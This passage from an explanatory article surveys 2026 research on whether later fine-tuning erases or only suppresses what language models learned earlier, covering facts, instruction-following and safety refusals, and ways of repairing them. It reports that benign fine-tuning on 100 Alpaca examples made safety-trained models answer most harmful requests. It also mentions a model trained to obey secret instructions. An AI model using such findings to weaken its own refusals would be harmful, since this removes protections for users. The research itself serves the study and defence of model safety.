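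This is strong evidence that the facts survived, but the model had learned those facts in pretraining. Fine-tuning had taught it to answer questions, and it was this ability that collapsed. The recovery step used questions about 50,000 people, which may have been enough to teach the skill again. The researchers' analysis also suggests that the fine-tuned part was damaged. The first 150 steps changed the weights along nearly the same directions as the original fine-tuning, and at that point the old and new losses had opposite slopes, so lowering the new loss tended to raise the old one. These steps undid the earlier training much as opposing examples would, even though the new questions contradicted nothing the model knew.

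Because the analysis pointed to the lowest layers of the network, Zheng and colleagues froze the bottom seven layers and the input embeddings, and stopped training once accuracy on the new questions passed 99%. This raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%. The best of four other methods that used no stored data reached 23% at the same level of new learning. Replaying a fifth of the old data reached 77%.

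Freezing was less reliable on real tasks. When the Llama 3 8B chat model learned eight tasks in a row, freezing three layers raised its final average score from 47.4 to 53.2. But in a fact-editing test, where the model had to learn a new format as well as new knowledge, freezing three layers from the start lowered the success rate from 62% to 54%.

In the eight-task sequence, accuracy on an old task sometimes fell to zero and then rebounded while the model was learning something else. This also hints at suppression, because the rebound is hard to explain if training had erased the skill, unless the later task happened to teach it again.

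*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) measures this more directly. The researchers added facts to a model one after another and tracked the log-probability of a sentence stating each fact. They scaled it the same way as retention, so that 0 is the value in the original model and 1 is the value just after the model learned the fact. Among facts taught by repeating a statement, those that the model could no longer give in answer to any test question still kept about 69% of the increase in log-probability.

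If training raised a sentence's log-probability from −20 to −5 and the model later kept 69% of that gain, the log-probability would be about −9.7. The sentence would be about 100 times less likely than at its peak, but still some 30,000 times more likely than before the model learned it. Most of the wrong answers were the newest fact, so newer facts seem to have displaced the old ones as the model's most likely answers.

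### Refusals as disrupted routing

*When Safety Routing Breaks*, from September 2026, applies a similar explanation to refusals. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B chat models extra safety training until they answered none of the harmful test requests. They then trained all the weights on 100 Alpaca examples for five epochs. Afterwards, a Llama model given 10,000 safety examples answered 59.6% of the harmful requests, and one given 256 answered 85.7%.

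These losses are unusually large, and the training was harsh. The first model's MMLU score also fell from 63% to 47%. When the researchers used an adapter instead, that model answered only 11% of the harmful requests, and its MMLU score did not fall.

To look for a surviving refusal signal, the researchers decoded the model's internal state after each layer as though it were the final one, a technique known as the logit lens. They then compared the scores of typical opening words:

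margin = highest score of any refusal word − highest score of any compliance word

In the safe model, the margin became positive towards the last layers. After the Alpaca training, the refusal score still rose from layer to layer, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher. The model still had a signal for refusing, but the signal for complying outweighed it.

The researchers also copied internal states from the safe model into the damaged one. Copying the state after the final layer restored 96.9% of the margin, but that state almost fully determines the next word, so copying it would restore the margin wherever the damage was. Copying earlier states had a weaker effect, which suggests that the damaged model's later layers can turn a state that would have led to refusal into one that leads to compliance.

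Refusals were easy to restore. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, 10 safety examples brought the unsafe-answer rate back to zero, and 50 were enough after 5,000 Alpaca examples. Starting each reply with "I'm sorry", without any retraining, cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in one model and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the other. The prefix result is only weak evidence that the safety training survived, because even a model without safety training would naturally continue "I'm sorry" with a refusal.

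According to the researchers, models learn to represent harmful content in pretraining, and safety training connects those representations to refusal. If so, the connection is what broke, and we can learn little about its fate from the fact that the representations survived. Ten examples may have repaired the connection or built a new one. They may also have made the model refuse too readily, which the tests run after recovery (general knowledge, reading comprehension and school science) would not have detected.

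### Adding the lost behaviour back

Weight arithmetic is a way to get instruction-following back without any examples. Jindal and colleagues subtract the base model's weights from the chat model's, which leaves the change that instruction training made. They then add this change to a base model that has been through training on new documents:

Δ = θ_chat − θ_base

θ_new = θ_updated base + Δ

If a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.58 in the chat model and 0.47 in the updated base model, then Δ is 0.08 and the new weight is 0.47 + 0.08 = 0.55. The table compares the resulting model with a Llama 3 chat model trained directly on the same billion tokens of news.

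| Test | Original chat model | Chat model trained on news | Updated base model + Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (average of four scores) | 44.6% | 31.7% | 47.8% |
| GSM8K, lenient scoring | 75.1% | 68.0% | 73.2% |
| GSM8K, strict scoring | 75.0% | 55.4% | 49.5% |
| MMLU | 63.8% | 65.5% | 67.5% |

On IFEval, the combined model's retention was 1.11, compared with 0.58 for the chat model trained directly. But it ended below the directly trained model on GSM8K's required answer format. Jindal and colleagues did not test how much of the news either model had learned.

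The damage depended on which model was trained on the news. Training the base model moved its weights by D, and adding D to the chat model (giving θ_base + Δ + D) left instruction-following intact. Training the chat model directly moved its weights by D′ instead (giving θ_base + Δ + D′) and weakened instruction-following. One plausible reason is that plain articles are less like the text the chat model was tuned to produce, so training on them pushes it away from its chat behaviour.

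The change Δ comes from stored copies and never goes through the later training, so the method would work just as well if that training had erased the behaviour completely. It therefore does not revive a faded behaviour, although Jindal and colleagues describe it as restoring one.

The method needs both the base model and the chat model, and it can fail when they don't match the model being repaired. Adding Llama 3.1's change to the Llama 3 base model worked well, averaging 47.6% on IFEval. Adding Qwen 2's change to the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 base model did not improve its IFEval score, which went from 22.9% to 22.7%. The chat version of that Qwen 2.5 model scores 30.5%.

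### Repairing a damaged model

The method in *Spectral Unforgetting*, by Abro and Tahir, starts from the damaged model itself. It needs no data and no training, but it does need a copy of the model from before the later training. For each matrix of weights, it works as follows:

1. Subtract the earlier weights from the later ones.
2. Break the difference into separate patterns, each with a strength (its singular value).
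3. Discard every pattern weaker than a threshold, which for a square matrix is about 2.86 times the median strength.
4. Add the remaining patterns to the earlier weights.

If the strengths are 9, 4, 1, 0.9 and 0.5, the median is 1, so the method keeps the patterns with strengths 9 and 4. Abro and Tahir reason that learning the new task creates a few strong patterns, while random differences between training batches leave many weak ones that damage other abilities.

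They tested the method on two small models, each trained on seven tasks. On average it reversed 81% of the damage to other abilities, and the models kept 97% of their scores on the new tasks. In the worst case, the Qwen model's school mathematics score had fallen from 93.0% to 1.1%, and the reported recovery of 87.6% implies a repaired score of about 82%. Averaging the earlier and later weights reversed 76% of the damage, but it lost more of the improvements that fine-tuning had brought on other tests.

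The repair also restored refusals in all four cases where later training had reduced them:

| Model | Later training | Refused before | Refused after | Refused after repair | Share of loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Commonsense puzzles | 96.0% | 81.0% | 94.5% | 90% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Commonsense puzzles | 88.0% | 75.5% | 84.0% | 68% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Encyclopedia questions | 87.5% | 84.5% | 87.5% | 100% |
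| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical questions | 87.5% | 79.0% | 84.0% | 59% |

The full recovery in the third row was from a loss of only three points, the smallest change that Abro and Tahir treat as real. In another case, medical training raised Qwen's refusal rate from 95.0% to 99.5%, and the repair then lowered it to 91.5%.

The repaired weights are a stored copy of the earlier weights plus part of the later change, so the returning refusals could come entirely from that copy. The result is good evidence that the damage can largely be separated from the new learning, but it does not show that the damaged model still contained the missing refusals.

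Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, leave the damaged model's weights alone and attach a small extra network to it. They run 150 general prompts through both the damaged model and the pretrained model it came from, and record how the internal states differ at each layer. A second network, trained on repairs of nine other fine-tuned models, uses these differences to generate the weights of the extra network. The extra network then corrects the model's final internal state:

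repaired state = damaged state + λ × correction

The network sets λ between 0 and 1 for each prompt. This value should be near 1 on general prompts and near 0 on prompts from the new task, where the damaged model already does well.

On 15 general tests, the repaired models reached 93.4% of the pretrained models' average score, but this figure includes ability they never lost. Judging by the published scores, the method recovered about 78% of the loss for Qwen2.5-7B and 50% for Llama 3.1 8B. The tests cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, so they do not show whether the method could restore refusals or instruction-following.

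Some of this recovery is probably new learning. On one test, the pretrained Qwen model scored 51.4%, the damaged model 59.9% and the repaired model 70.4%, so the repair must have done more than restore what was lost. The researchers had trained the source repairs on general questions with answers. They also tried a single shared correction that ignored how each Qwen model had changed. On average, it scored 2.2 points lower than the tailored version, compared with a total gain of about 7 points, so most of the benefit did not depend on what each model had forgotten.

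### What quick relearning proves

Fast relearning shows that the damaged model is a good starting point for learning the behaviour, but a capable model may learn it quickly even if nothing of the original training remains. To test whether anything remains, researchers need to compare the model with a similar control model that never had the behaviour, giving the control the same later training and then the same relearning examples.

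savings = 1 − (steps to relearn ÷ steps the control needs to learn)

If ten examples restore refusals in the damaged model but the control also learns to refuse from ten, the savings are zero. The test should also include safe requests, as XSTest does. Neither *When Safety Routing Breaks* nor a small test by Zheng and colleagues has such a control. In the Zheng test, training on ten examples of an obedient identity cut Llama 2's safety score from 100% to zero, and training on ten refusals brought it back to about 99%. Because the first step used training that opposed refusal, the test would provide little evidence about decay under unrelated training even with a control.

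The closest comparison for refusals comes from Hsiung and colleagues, who mixed safety examples into training on conversation summaries. The model with earlier safety training ended up safer, but the examples reduced unsafe answers by about as much in the model without that training. Safety examples can therefore have a large effect even when there is no suppressed behaviour to restore.

In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) ran the proper control on speech recognition. To imitate children who are adopted abroad and forget their first language, they trained a model to transcribe German, then switched it to French. Its accuracy at predicting German text from speech fell to 25.9%, about the same as with shuffled audio (25.4%).

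When retrained on German, the model that had learned German before French reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had learned only French. It also needed 12.8% fewer steps than models that had learned English before French, so the advantage came mainly from German and not from having learned any two languages. The model had therefore kept something from German that helped it relearn the language. But if a French-only model needed 1,000 steps, the model that had once known German would still need 857. Without the French-only models as a control, it would be easy to mistake this mostly ordinary learning for recovery.

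### The case for erasure

The same speech models provide some of the best evidence that later training can erase what a model has learned. Plantinga and colleagues tested how well each layer's signals could identify German speech sounds. The models that had once learned German had an advantage in the lowest four of 12 layers and a smaller one in the middle four, but none in the top four. The relearning advantage shrank the most when the researchers swapped the lowest layers with those of a French-only model.

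The researchers suggest that low layers last because all the later layers depend on them, while training can easily revise high layers. If refusals or a character's voice depend mainly on high layers, later training could remove them more thoroughly than it removes basic language skills. This is uncertain, both because learning to transcribe French is very different from fine-tuning a chat model on an unrelated task and because Zheng and colleagues found that the decisive changes in their biography experiment began in the lowest layers.

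The repairs don't rule out erasure either. Most recover only part of the loss, and several take the missing behaviour from an earlier copy of the model. Weight arithmetic, *Spectral Unforgetting* and the distillation step by Thinking Machines, in which the original model acted as the teacher, all rely on such a copy. A developer who has kept it can restore a behaviour even if training erased it completely. Without it, recovery depends much more on what the damaged model still contains.

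Narrow habits may leave the least behind. Refusing a dangerous request draws on an understanding of harm that the model gained in pretraining, so even a new connection between that understanding and refusal takes little training. The Llama model's habit of obeying secret instructions has much less to build on, and it did not return during further Alpaca training. This doesn't prove that training had erased the habit, because nothing in Alpaca required it. A relearning test could show whether it survived. The original training used 43,000 examples, so if a few dozen restored the habit in the damaged model but did little for an untouched Llama, most of it must have survived.
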